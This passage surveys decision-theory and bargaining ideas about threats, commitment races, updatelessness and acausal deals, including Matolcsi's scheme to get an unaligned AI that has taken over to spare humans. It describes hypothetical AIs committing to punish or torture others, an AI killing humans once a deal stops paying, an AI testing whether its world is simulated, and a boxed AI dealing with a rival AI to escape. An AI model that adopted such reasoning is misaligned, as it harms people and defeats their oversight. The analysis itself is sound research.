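A more general objection is that threateners can reason in the same way as their targets. The target wants to be known for refusing even if it will be punished, and the threatener wants to be known for punishing refusals even if the target will never give in. Each wants the other to adapt, and nothing in this reasoning favours the target. Targets may be better at cooperating with each other, since every refusal makes threats less profitable in general, but that depends on which agents exist and how they reason, and doesn't follow from decision theory alone.

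### Answering an unfair offer

An agent that refuses every deal it considers unfair may miss out on deals with partners who honestly disagree about fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky looks for a way to accept some of these deals without encouraging others to demand more.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds by agents who can read each other's code. In each round, both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

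Suppose one agent will cooperate in three of four rounds and defect in the other, provided that its partner cooperates in all four. It would get 14 and its partner 9. That is more than the partner would get by defecting throughout, but Yudkowsky thinks the partner should refuse. If it would accept 9, everyone who could read its code would offer it only 9.

Suppose the other agent sincerely believes that a fair result would be 13 for itself and 11 for its partner. Accepting this would reward agents for having self-serving ideas of fairness. But the partner can safely accept a deal in which it gets 10 and the other agent gets 11, because the other agent would have got 12 by agreeing to an equal split. The partner hasn't gained by holding out either, since it would have got 11 by accepting the other agent's proposal. Both do worse than under that proposal, but better than the 8 each would get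 with no agreement.

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if both sides do worse than they would in a fair one. An agent could make a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is less fair to the agent and also worse for its partner. For example, the list could start with 100 each, then give the agent 98 and its partner 99, then 96 and 98. If the partner makes a similar list, the two lists should meet unless the agents' ideas of fairness are very different.

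Stuart Armstrong suggested in a comment that each agent should get what the other considers fair for it. In the example, they would get 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another commenter objected that an agent's idea of fairness would then affect only its partner's payoff. An agent that took even slight pleasure in its partner's losses could become less generous without losing anything itself, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule it would lose something. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, develops Yudkowsky's idea mathematically for any number of players, giving each a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

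The same principle works for take-it-or-leave-it offers if the agent accepts unfair ones only some of the time. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder thinks 5 each is fair, but the proposer wants to keep 7. If the responder accepts with probability just under 5/7, the proposer gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it would have done better to offer an equal split. In general, if the proposer tries to keep k units, where k is more than 5, any acceptance probability below 5/k has this effect.

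| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability just under | Responder's average payoff | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 4.44 |

Always refusing less than 5 would discourage unfair offers just as well, but the responder would get nothing from a partner who made one anyway. The responder doesn't have to work out why the partner made the offer, because it refuses with the same probability whether the partner is greedy, mistaken or bound by an earlier commitment.

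The approach also applies to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve they get 0, and if they crash they get −100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each 2 on average. If one driver has instead committed to going straight, the other can swerve with a probability of just over 97%, so that the committed driver gets slightly less than 2 on average. This avoids most of the crashes that never swerving would cause, without encouraging such commitments as always swerving would.

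### What partial refusal costs a weak party

In Chicken, a small chance of refusal is enough to deter a threat because a crash is so bad for the driver who made it. Alice would lose only $500 by pressing her button, so Bob has to refuse at least two thirds of the time to deter her. If she threatens him anyway and always carries out her threats, refusing that often leaves him with $3,000 on average, compared with $9,000 if he always pays. When a strong party can do a lot of harm at little loss to itself, a weak party that wants to deter threats can give in much less often.

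Refusing an unfair trade is less dangerous, but most of the loss may still fall on the weak party. In the earlier example with 100 and 4 units, the strong party gains 1.05 and the weak party gains 0.43 under the Nash solution. If the strong party insisted on getting 2.9 units for 1.1, it would gain 1.80 and the weak party only 0.10. A weak party that considers the Nash solution fair should accept this with just under 58% probability. That reduces its average gain to 0.06 and the strong party's to just under 1.05. The strong party loses less than 1% of what it has, so the policy will influence it only if it cares about small gains.

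The weak party also has to know the strong party's payoffs to calculate the right probability of accepting an unfair offer. If it overestimates how much the strong party would lose from a refusal, it will accept too often and make unfair offers profitable. A cautious weak party will therefore refuse more often than it needs to, and if it knows nothing about the payoffs behind a threat, its only safe policy is never to give in. Yudkowsky adds that the calculation must include the other party's other opportunities. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't deter them if they can buy the other half elsewhere at the same price.

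The strong party can also gain by predicting the weak party's decision. Suppose the weak party decides whether to accept by running a program that produces random-looking numbers, and the strong party can run the same program. The strong party then keeps 7 units when the result would be acceptance and offers an equal split otherwise, which gets it about 6.43 units on average. The weak party could prevent this by using an unpredictable physical process, such as radioactive decay, so that the strong party would know only the probability of acceptance.

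### A bargaining rule that ignores some threats

Another approach is to use a bargaining rule under which threats have little or no effect on the division. Under many existing rules, threats have a substantial effect. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* examines this problem in several of them, including the CoCo value (short for "cooperative-competitive"), which applies when the parties can pay each other. To calculate it, one imagines a contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The better a party would do in this contest, the more it gets from the deal.

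In the button case, Alice and Bob can have at most $20,000 between them. If Alice presses the button, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing. The CoCo value gives her half the total plus half the difference between these two amounts, or $14,750. Bob would have to pay her $4,750, the same as under the Nash solution with her threat as the disagreement point.

The ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, from 2022, avoids this. One party goes first and chooses an action, assuming that the other will respond in whatever way is best for itself. The first party can pay the other to choose a response that is more useful to the first party, but only needs to cover what the other gives up by doing so. The first party thus gets everything it can without leaving the other worse off than the other's own best response would. If a different plan would create a larger total, the second party can propose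 it and keep the extra gain, as long as the first party still gets as much as before. The ROSE value is the average of the results when each party goes first.

The calculation is simple if only Alice can act and Bob can only pay. Acting only for herself, Alice would leave the button alone and have $10,000, so Bob owes her nothing, or perhaps a cent to settle the matter. In the flood, she would leave the gate open and keep $9,500, but closing it would leave her with $9,000. Bob pays her the $500 difference and keeps $10,500. The rule distinguishes the threat from the rescue by what Alice would do if she acted only for herself, so no one has to agree on the right default.

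Suppose every party has buttons that reduce the others' payoffs by fixed amounts, and can press them without reducing its own payoff, whatever anyone else does. Adding these buttons doesn't change the ROSE value, however much harm they could do. The ROSE value also always gives each party at least what it could secure for itself against the worst the others could do.

The rule protects Bob from extortion, but it gives little to people who provide a service. Alice gets none of the surplus from saving Bob's money. A baker with a loaf he would otherwise throw away gets only a cent for it. If he called the customer before baking and the ingredients cost $1, he would get $1.01. A weak party that only provided a service to a strong payer would recover its costs and get almost nothing more.

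The guarantee also doesn't cover threats that depend on how the target responds. Suppose Bob can choose between an option worth 10 to him and nothing to Alice, and one worth 6 to him and 4 to her. If she has no actions of her own, the ROSE value gives Bob 10 and Alice nothing. Now suppose she can ruin only the first option. If she goes first, Bob's best response is worth 6 to him, so she gets 4. If Bob goes first, he still gets 10. On average, she gets 2 and he gets 8, so the threat benefits her. Her gain is the same whether she would reduce his first option to nothing or make it a thousand times worse.

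The definition also assumes that the parties can pay each other and measure their gains in the same money, which agents in different regions can't do. The rule can work without money if the parties use an imaginary currency whose exchange rate depends on the deal itself, but some bargaining problems then have more than one solution. Two distant agents would both have to be using the rule and pick the same solution. A strong party that does better under the CoCo value has no obvious reason to switch unless its partners would refuse to deal on CoCo terms.

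### When predicting more makes an agent worse off

A weak party might avoid these problems by committing to a demand before the strong party decides what to offer. Committing first seems to require speed, and the strong party is usually faster. But Drescher's agent-simulates-predictor problem shows how greater computing power can leave an agent moving second.

The problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor exactly, but the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms.

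The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the first box is full. Its choice no longer seems to affect the contents, so it does better to take both boxes either way. The predictor doesn't need to simulate the agent to know that an agent of this kind will learn the prediction and take both boxes, so it leaves the first box empty. The agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't run the simulation might have left the second box and received $1 million.

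The agent loses because of how it uses its power. If it had decided to take only the first box whatever the simulation showed, and the predictor could recognise this, it would have got the million, but it would have had to leave $1,000 behind while knowing what was in both boxes. In Slepnev's number game, the updateless agent has the same difficulty when it discovers that the human has written 9.

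### Commitment races

Both parties may want the advantage of committing first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the situation came about. He calls them "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation may restrain them unless the stakes are high enough. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely determine what the other does, like a driver in Chicken who throws out the steering wheel.

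Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments by the time it makes its own, not on clock time. A commitment made in ignorance today can come "before" one made a thousand years ago by an agent that had already predicted it. A slow thinker can therefore be first, while a fast one may learn so much about its partner that it has already begun to adapt. This is the main way being simple could help a weak party, because its commitment is easy to predict and it has learned little that could change its mind.

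In the earlier example where B has 100 units and A has 10, whichever commits first can claim nearly all of the surplus. If both try this without knowing what the other is doing, there is no deal. B then loses at most 5% of what it could have had, while A loses about 70%. A strong party can withstand many such failures, so it may be more willing to risk one. The weak party gains more if its gamble succeeds but loses relatively more if it fails.

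Failed commitments can do much more harm if they include punishments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They learn about each other years later and are locked into all-out war. The amount of damage may have little to do with how much the two rules differ. In the example with 100 and 4 units, the strong party's payoff under these rules differs by less than a hundredth of a unit if the narrow version of Kalai-Smorodinsky is used.

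A clever agent could presumably foresee this, but Kokotajlo argues that waiting would put it at a disadvantage. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better individually by committing before the others. An AI might therefore make its commitments while it is still worse at this kind of reasoning than the people who built it.

Another objection is that people rarely end up in such conflicts. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself more easily than a person, by changing its code, and could make its commitment more credible. Some AIs might be harder to retaliate against, and reputation might matter less to them. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, which would have ended badly if she had been able to commit to it.

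Kokotajlo presents his claims as "weakly held" and isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. He hopes that an AI rash enough to commit before thinking would fall for so many other bad arguments that it could never become dangerous, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on this.

### Does updatelessness remove the race?

One common answer is that advanced agents will be updateless. An updateless agent doesn't have to rush to commit, because it already acts on the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. If that policy was to refuse threats, finding out that its partner has made one doesn't weaken its position. It can also learn as much as it likes, since it will use the information only in ways it would have endorsed beforehand.

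This protects an agent from its own later temptations, but it doesn't determine which policy the agent should choose. That depends on its prior, meaning its beliefs before it learned anything about its partner. In Chicken with the payoffs given above, going straight is better than swerving if the other driver is more than about 95% likely to swerve. An agent whose prior gives a 96% chance of this will adopt a policy of going straight. If it meets another agent with the same prior and policy, they crash, because neither will abandon the policy that looked best in advance, even after learning that the other has adopted it too.

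Updateless agents don't have to be this stubborn. Their policy could be to study the other driver and swerve if necessary. But if a driver is known to do this, the other has a reason to commit to going straight. So each agent has to decide in advance when its behaviour should depend on what it learns. Using more information helps it avoid crashes but makes it easier to exploit. The right balance depends on what other agents are like, and agents with different priors can choose policies that clash.

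Superintelligences may not be able to avoid commitment races simply by being clever. Intelligence helps with tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but a better player finds it no easier to beat an equally improved copy of itself. More intelligent agents may find more reliable ways to cooperate, but they also become better at finding ways to get a little more than their partners. It isn't clear which ability will grow faster.

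An agent could let its behaviour depend on what it works out by thinking but not on what it observes. It would then have no reason to avoid thinking, which removes much of the pressure to commit early. It could still cooperate with a predictor after seeing that the box was full. However, in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent learns the contents of the box by computation, so this rule would lead it to take both boxes. Other agents that keep some of their policies independent of their reasoning may also be able to exploit an agent that doesn't.

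Another proposal delays the commitment without giving it up completely. A small program thinks for a short time and chooses a policy, which the rest of the agent follows for a long period. The small program keeps learning, but much more slowly than the rest, so it may eventually change the policy. Other agents can rely on the policy in the meantime, and an early mistake need not be permanent. But the agent still has to choose a learning speed slow enough that others can't influence the small program, without getting stuck with a bad policy for most of the time that matters.

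Yudkowsky's approach to unfair offers could make early commitments less attractive. If everyone accepted an aggressive demand just rarely enough to make it unprofitable, nobody would gain by making one first. The agents would still need similar ideas about what is fair. An agent that thinks it deserves most of the gains will see its partner's refusals as an unfair demand, and may have committed in advance to punishing them.

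### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) proposes that each agent finish thinking and commit before it simulates the other. To show the danger of simulating first, the post describes a peaceful civilisation that simulates worlds where a paperclip maximiser took over. The simulated AI knows that some of its simulators are watching, and announces that it will one day simulate them in turn and torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. The simulators check its code and find that the threat is sincere. If they had first bound themselves never to give in, the AI would have had no reason to threaten them.

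On this view, an agent doesn't need to hurry to commit. It only has to do so before it reads the other agent's commitment and before its own thinking becomes too complicated for the other to simulate. A superintelligence could think for a very long time before it reached either deadline.

The agents might still make incompatible commitments, so the post includes a way to limit the damage. Suppose each commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They start with 50% each, and the first step reduces this to 49%. Both are now two points short, so each destroys one more point of the other's share. This leaves both further short, so they destroy more, until they settle at 47% each. Together they lose 6% of the pie over a small disagreement, but they avoid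 an all-out war.

The additional punishment makes an agent lose something by asking for too much. Without it, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, because it would get 70% from a partner that had asked for only 30% and still get 49% from a partner that had asked for 51%.

Larger disagreements cause much larger losses. If each agent claims 60% and follows the same rules, both end with 20%. If a strong party claims 70% and a weak one claims 40%, each loses 20 points, leaving the strong party with 50% and the weak party with 20%. The weak party therefore loses half of its claim, while the strong party loses less than a third. The weak party also has to be able to destroy part of the strong party's share. If it can only withhold its own contribution, the strong party risks less by claiming too much.

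The proposal was meant for two superintelligences in different parts of the universe. When a commenter asked why an AI would bargain with humanity, the author agreed that an AI that can take whatever it wants will do so. Committing first doesn't help a party that controls nothing the other needs.

Within a few days of publishing the post, the author had found two problems with it. The first is that an agent may not be able to avoid looking, because while deciding which commitment to make, it might imagine its partner accurately enough to be influenced by the partner's threats. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working at that point.

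The second problem seemed potentially fatal. Suppose an agent that has committed to refusing unfair demands considers an exception: it will give in to a partner as inflexible as a rock with an ultimatum painted on it, but only if the partner became inflexible without knowing about the exception. This seems to help the agent, because it avoids a damaging conflict without rewarding anyone who becomes a rock in response to the exception. But if all sensible agents add the exception, becoming a rock works for anyone who doesn't know that it will. This gives the advantage to agents that bind themselves early and understand little, and the race to commit first begins again. After this, the author claimed only that the method might prevent a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

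One commenter thinks that rocks can be deterred. A rock can't respond to a refusal, but somebody decided to create or become it, and a policy of refusing rocks makes that decision less attractive. If most rocks turn out to be former greedy negotiators, agents will learn to suspect all rocks, and disguising oneself as one will stop working. The post's author conceded that this might be a better account than the one in the post, but became less certain that the races end fairly.

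The commenter's reply works only if the agent that became a rock could have anticipated the refusal. That seems doubtful if the agent was too simple to simulate its more intelligent partner. The author suggests that even a complex mind may make some decisions using simple reasoning, which a much simpler mind could imagine. A weak party might then foresee that a strong party would refuse an outrageous demand, even if it could predict nothing else about the strong party.

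## Will the strong party keep the deal once it learns more?

In an acausal deal, neither party sees whether the other has complied, so neither can respond to a breach as a supplier does when it stops delivering to a customer who hasn't paid. A party that works out the deal again after learning which world it is in, or how strong it is, may find that it no longer has a reason to give anything.

The parties can't renegotiate by proposing new terms, but each can redo the calculation with new information, and parties that have learned different things will get different answers. A good predictor would foresee this and give nothing to begin with, so an unstable deal is more likely never to form than to break down halfway.

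### How much can a party learn before it wants to leave?

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a 50% chance of gaining power. Both may benefit from agreeing that whoever gains power will also do something for the other. But if Alice learns before committing that she will be the powerful one, she may no longer have a reason to take part.

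Suppose the winner controls 100 units of resources, and each agent's utility is the square root of the units that go to its own values. Without a deal, the winner's utility is 10 and the loser's is 0, so at even odds each agent's expected utility is 5. If the winner hands over half of the units, both get about 7.07. But if Alice knows she has won, she can get 10 by keeping everything.

Let w be Alice's probability of winning and s the share that the winner hands over. She still wants the deal when

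(1 − w)√s > w(1 − √(1 − s)).

| Share the winner hands over | Alice wants to leave once her chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 71% |

If she valued resources linearly, she would want to leave the deal once she thought it more than 50% likely that she had won, however small the share she would give up. With diminishing returns, she can become much more confident that she has won before the deal stops being worthwhile, and the smaller the share, the more confident she can become. But if she learns for certain that she has won and decides based on that knowledge, she will want to leave even if the share is only 1%.

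### What different agents do after learning

A CDT agent keeps the deal only while it thinks it may be in a simulation. Under Matolcsi's offer of 10 planets for one, such an AI gains by sparing people as long as it puts the probability that it is simulated above 1/11. It will soon learn more, because the simulators would reveal themselves once they had checked its behaviour. If nobody appears, the AI has good evidence that its world is real. It then stops sparing people, unless it has already changed itself so that it can't stop.

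An EDT agent keeps its side of the deal because its choice is evidence about the other agent's choice. It loses this reason if it learns what the other agent did, since its own choice then provides no further evidence. It also loses this reason if it changes so much that it no longer reasons like the other agent. This could easily happen to an AI that starts out slightly smarter than its makers and then improves itself for years.

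The agent could modify itself while the link still exists. To see what kind of successor an EDT agent would choose, Finnveden imagines Alice and Bob each choosing one of two programs to play a game for them. Each side's program can pay $1 to give the other side $10. One program always keeps its dollar. The other is updateless and follows the policy that looks best by its maker's original beliefs. Two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. But Alice thinks her choice of program tells her nothing about Bob's, and she gives him a 50% chance of picking each.

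The updateless program would pay, because it calculates that paying gains $4 on average (half of $10, minus the $1). But Alice expects an average of $5 from Bob's side whichever program she picks, so she picks the one that keeps her dollar. Finnveden suspects that, in general, the correlations of an EDT agent's successor won't lead it to cooperate, but that it will try to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with when the parent made the change.

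A weak party can gain from this if the strong party's reasoning still somewhat resembled its own at that moment. The successor will then keep helping the weak party even after it no longer resembles it at all. A weak party whose reasoning had no resemblance to the strong party's at that moment gets nothing, even if the successor later comes to reason the same way.

An updateless agent doesn't need to modify itself to keep a deal, because it never decides based only on what it learns later. If keeping the deal was the best policy under its prior, it does so even after learning that it has won and that nobody is watching.

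### The evidence an EDT agent looks for

An EDT agent's successor will still investigate, since its parent may have been wrong about whom it was correlated with. What it learns can make a deal possible as well as end one. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test would show whether their influence over each other is 50 percentage points or only 10. At 50 points, paying gains Alice 50 cents on average. At 10 points, it loses her 70 cents. If both results are equally likely, paying without the test loses her an average of 10 cents. If she takes the test and pays only when it shows 50 points, she gains 25 cents on average, minus the price of the test.

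When influence runs in a circle, as it did earlier from Alice to Bob to Charlie and back to Alice, learning more can raise or lower an agent's gain, depending on which influence it checks. In Finnveden's version, Carol takes Charlie's place, and each agent can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice gains 50 cents on average by helping Carol. Now suppose an agent can pay 10 cents to learn whether any one of these influences is total or non-existent, with even odds. If Alice checks her own influence over Bob and helps Carol only if it exists, Bob is likely to apply the same rule to his influence over Carol, and Alice's average gain falls to 15 cents. If she checks Carol's influence over her instead, her average gain rises to 90 cents.

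A strong party that reasons like this keeps helping weak parties that could have influenced it, largely regardless of whether it can influence them.

The strong party also has to be careful about what it treats as evidence. If Alice takes her own decision as given, Carol appears to have no influence over it, since nothing could now change it. Every deal of this kind would then collapse. Finnveden shows that other evidence might raise Carol's influence from 50% to 100% or lower it to zero, but leaves it unchanged on average, as long as the evidence doesn't result from Alice's decision. A weak party therefore has no general reason to fear that a strong one will investigate their correlation.

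These results assume that no agent can predict or observe another's choice. They apply to ECL but not directly to Matolcsi's scheme, where the simulators watch what the AI does.

An EDT agent that can't modify itself is a less reliable partner. Its later self will help only those who have influence over that later self, so the agent may prefer not to learn things that would change whom it helps. It may also want to avoid learning too much about its own bargaining position. Finnveden suggests that the parties might do best to first fix their shares of bargaining power based on their present beliefs, and only then investigate what each can usefully do for the others. He thinks the problem shouldn't be very difficult, but he knows of no neat algorithm that solves it.

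### Why the AI has to bind itself early

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a deal in which the AI must bind itself before it becomes much smarter or better informed. Matolcsi expects the simulations to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over the world, but he doesn't rely on them to fool the giant minds it might build later. Until it has bound itself, the AI must not build successors that could see through the deception. It also must not start settling space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to simulate a much bigger world, or deliberately run computations that would take them a lot of computing power to simulate.

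Afterwards, it can do all of these things. As it expands, it will become increasingly confident that its world is real, because simulators would be unlikely to create so much of a universe. By then, its commitment will prevent it from acting on that confidence.

The AI must be clever enough to make a commitment that will hold for all its successors for a billion years, but not yet clever enough to recognise a simulation. Matolcsi allows it as much time as it needs, but he doesn't show that it would become able to make such a commitment before it could recognise a simulation.

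An AI that commits early also can't use what it might later learn about humans. A commenter on the post points out that an AI would need evidence, such as how intelligent humans are, to know that they would never have managed to align an AI. If it must commit before gathering this evidence, even a civilisation with no hope of aligning an AI could benefit. Another commenter sees no need to require early commitment, since superintelligences that trade acausally can deliberate as long as they like. That may be true of updateless agents, but a CDT agent that took its time would discover that it had no reason to keep the deal.

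Another commenter points out that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after the takeover, when it may still be poor at predicting what distant civilisations will do. If its early behaviour doesn't depend on whether the winners would reward it, they have no reason to reward it. The commenter thinks a well-specified, binding promise by humans could perhaps solve this, but that aliens or humans in other branches would have to make similar promises.

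The AI might instead postpone its decision, keeping people alive until it could run powerful simulations of its own and killing them then if the trade turned out to be a bad one. This would break Matolcsi's rules, but it might not be so bad for the humans. One commenter notes that most of the AI's expected losses from keeping them alive come before it is really smart. By the time it could make an informed decision, it would gain little more than the resources of one planet by killing them.

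### Could the AI recognise the real world?

The signs Soares gives that a world is real, such as its vast computing power, are less convincing if the simulators have settled much of the universe. Matolcsi suggests that if computer simulations weren't good enough, the simulators could let life evolve on physical planets, surround the planets with fake stars and watch through tiny robots. They could also interfere with the AI's senses and thinking. The AI can't be sure how much computing power exists outside its world, or whether physics is the same there.

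The AI could reason about probabilities instead of looking for flaws. Matolcsi imagines an AI that knows only that evolved species keep control of their AI in half of all branches, and that each species that keeps control runs two simulations of an AI takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so the AI should assign probability 2/3 to being in a simulation. He argues that the details of its world, such as the strength of gravity or the name of its creator, are equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated, so they shouldn't change this probability.

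One commenter replies that an ideal reasoner would expect most simulations to differ noticeably from anything physics really produces, because almost none of the plausible histories actually happened. If it found no difference, it would conclude that its world was real. The commenter admits that this requires the reasoner to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind could do.

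The winners might not need a simulation. If they found real aliens about to launch a rogue AI, as in the case that made Soares withdraw his argument about sampling, they could hide nearby and reward or stop the AI depending on how it treated the aliens. Any test would correctly show the AI that its world was real, but the winners would still be watching. Soares notes, however, that such species may not exist within reach and that hiding from them may take a lot of resources.

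In other cases, he still thinks it would be very hard to fool a superintelligence, even for another superintelligence. The simulators might have to intercept many of the AI's checks on its own reasoning, which would strain the trade and bring it close to being a threat. If they couldn't fool the AI, he expects they could get much less from it in the trade.

An updateless AI whose prior favoured exchanging planets with the winners wouldn't need to be fooled.

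### Insurance between planets

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Ryan Greenblatt presents the deal as insurance. He imagines three planets, each with a species that puts its risk of an AI takeover at 50%. The risks are independent, and each species would give as much as 1/1000 of its future resources to avoid dying. They would all like an agreement under which any species that avoids a takeover pays the AIs on the other planets to spare their makers. A species that would have refused to pay gets no help if its own AI takes over.

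The agreement raises each species' chance of surviving from 50% to 87.5%, because everyone survives unless all three lose. This assumes that one winner has enough resources to rescue the other two.

Greenblatt then supposes that each species could learn, by thinking a little longer, that its own risk is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. A species that finds it is safe gains almost nothing from staying, since it has at most a one in a billion chance of needing rescue, and it may have to give up a thousandth of everything it owns. If it cares only about itself and decides by what it now knows, it leaves. If three doomed species remain, the chance that any of them will win and be able to help the others is about one in 3 million. All the species would have done better to make the agreement binding before any of them learned its risk.

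Soares compares this to a lifelong smoker with a huge tumour who asks healthy people to share his medical bills. The smoker could say that the healthy people would have joined an insurance pool before anyone knew who had a tumour, but they could reply that they don't smoke. Greenblatt answers that people would want to join the pool at age 10, before any of them had started smoking. He thinks an updateless agent would stay in the pool after learning its risk, just as it would honour a bet on the 20th digit of pi that it could have looked up.

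Soares thinks that whoever offers such a bet is paying the agent to make a decision that doesn't depend on a particular fact, so the agent should accept only if the payment is worth more than being able to use that fact. An agent usually loses little by ignoring a late digit of pi. But a civilisation's competence is closely connected to how it reasons about everything, so he thinks a competent civilisation should refuse to ignore its own competence. He compares the insurance to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print.

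Soares still expects advanced civilisations to honour some deals after the benefit has arrived. His example is a driver who rescues a stranded man from the desert only because she predicts he will pay her when they reach a cash machine. Soares says he would pay because, when he imagines refusing at the machine, he imagines dying in the desert, and not because he had promised to. He thinks competent civilisations would spend resources to rescue branches of their own history that went wrong. He doubts they would do the same for much less competent aliens, because competent civilisations could instead insure themselves against likelier dangers, such as a few of their own members launching an AI too early.

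Greenblatt replies that the pool could work with only civilisations that seem about as competent as ours, none of which yet knows how it will do. Even if the facts about alignment turned out to be quite bad, he expects that more than 0.1% of them would keep control of their AI, which he thinks is easily enough to rescue the rest. But Soares's worry that such civilisations would tend to fail together still applies. In the three-planet case, if there were a 90% chance that all three would share the same fate, the agreement would raise each one's chance of survival only from 50% to about 54%.

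### How far back does updatelessness have to reach?

The AI in Matolcsi's scheme has to reason as if it didn't yet know how often humans win. Suppose it first put their chance at 20% and later learns that it is one in a million. By the first estimate, exchanging one planet for 10 gains the AI an average of 2 planets and loses it 0.8. By the later one, it gains a hundred-thousandth of a planet and loses nearly a whole one. The AI will keep the deal only if it goes on using the first estimate, and updatelessness alone doesn't determine which estimate it should use.

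The insurance requires agents to set aside what they know about their own civilisation's competence. Another commenter thinks this may be easier than Soares suggests, because an aligned AI would hand over the promised resources on humans' behalf, and its reasoning needn't have much to do with how competent its makers were. It could consider all the physical facts about a civilisation's history and leave out only some of the logical facts that determine whether such histories end well. The commenter guesses there is a 30% chance that such insurance would save humanity to a substantial extent after a takeover, if no way that used fewer resources did.

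An updateless AI might go back even further and choose its policy from a point where it didn't know what it would value. If it could have turned out to share human values, it might adopt a policy of doing something for humans whatever it turned out to want. This could save humans even if they had nothing to offer.

But it isn't clear why an AI would reason this way. By the time it can change how it makes decisions, it probably knows that it wants paperclips, and being generous to values it might have had won't get it more paperclips. The AI would also have to compare a saved Earth with a planet's worth of paperclips from a standpoint with no values to compare them by.

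An AI doesn't need to go back this far to exchange planets with the winners. It can want paperclips throughout, because the winners would give it paperclips. It only has to be updateless about whether the winners exist or how common they are.

### Would the winners pay?

In the worlds where humans keep control, they become the strong party and learn that they no longer need rescuing. Matolcsi worries that a million years after he had stopped fearing for everyone he knows, even he would see keeping the deal only as a waste of 10 good planets.

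One commenter thinks nobody can commit to keeping the deal, because nothing people do today would bind them after such a transformation. Another thinks Matolcsi shouldn't try to commit, because acausal trade could involve dangers nobody understands yet. This commenter thinks he should promise only to consider the matter carefully when the time comes. Matolcsi agrees that an unconditional promise could expose him to blackmail. But he suspects that if he thinks it over carefully once he is out of danger, he will conclude that he was a total utilitarian all along.

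He promises that if humans win and he is alive to see it, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, put a significant fraction of his own resources into it. The promise holds as long as no unknown objection turns up and the scheme takes only a small part of the universe. These conditions excuse him if the facts turn out to be different, but not if he merely stops being afraid.

A commenter on the post argues that promises like this matter only under fairly narrow conditions. Winners who cared as much about other universes as about their own could decide later to do what they would have promised, because they would still care about people in the lost worlds. A CDT agent would see no point in using its promise to influence what distant aliens promise, and an updateless agent would do what a useful commitment requires without having made one. The promise is useful mainly to people who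 follow EDT and care much less about other worlds than about their own, and these people also have the most reason to break it.

Winners who cared only about the real world, and thought there was just one, would have even less reason to keep the deal, because they would know that the worlds where humans lost had never existed. One participant in the discussion, who cares only about what is real, rejects updatelessness for this reason and doesn't want to pretend to have other preferences. Another is puzzled that such a person would ever want to bind a later self who knows more about which world is real. The first replies that the two selves have different incentives. In the desert, for example, the man wants the driver to predict that he will pay, but once he reaches the cash machine he would rather keep his money.

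The commenter who doubts that anyone can commit thinks future people might follow an updateless policy if they believed it was right, but not because somebody had promised it in 2024. An AI deciding whether to spare humans would therefore have to predict what those future people will come to believe about ethics and decision theory. Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly to give such an AI evidence that some people would want to keep their side of the deal.

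## Do other agents make the deal more or less stable?

Suppose a strong party wants one batch of paperclips, worth 10 units to it, and a weak party can make the batch by giving up 1 unit, so a trade creates a surplus of 9. If both value units linearly, the Nash solution sets the price at 5.5, and each gains 4.5. Now suppose a second weak party can make the same batch at the same sacrifice, but the strong party still wants only one. The supplier that misses out would rather sell for 5 than not sell at all. The other would then rather sell for 4.5, and the price keeps falling until it is close to 1 and the strong party gets nearly the whole surplus.

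Agents without contact can't make these bids. But the strong party can work out the least each supplier would accept and deal only with the one that would accept less, and the suppliers can foresee this. A supplier with an advantage does better. If the second supplier had to give up 3 units to make the batch, the first could receive almost 3, for a net gain of almost 2.

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares lists competition among the obstacles for humans who hold an AI in a box. If other teams are building similar AIs and aren't far behind, he writes, the next AI in line "can predictably underbid you", and the boxed AI may make a deal with it instead. He doesn't give the terms, but suppose the next AI is certain to take over if the boxed AI stays in its box, and would then give the boxed AI 70% of the universe. If the humans ask for more than 30%, the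 boxed AI would get more by waiting.

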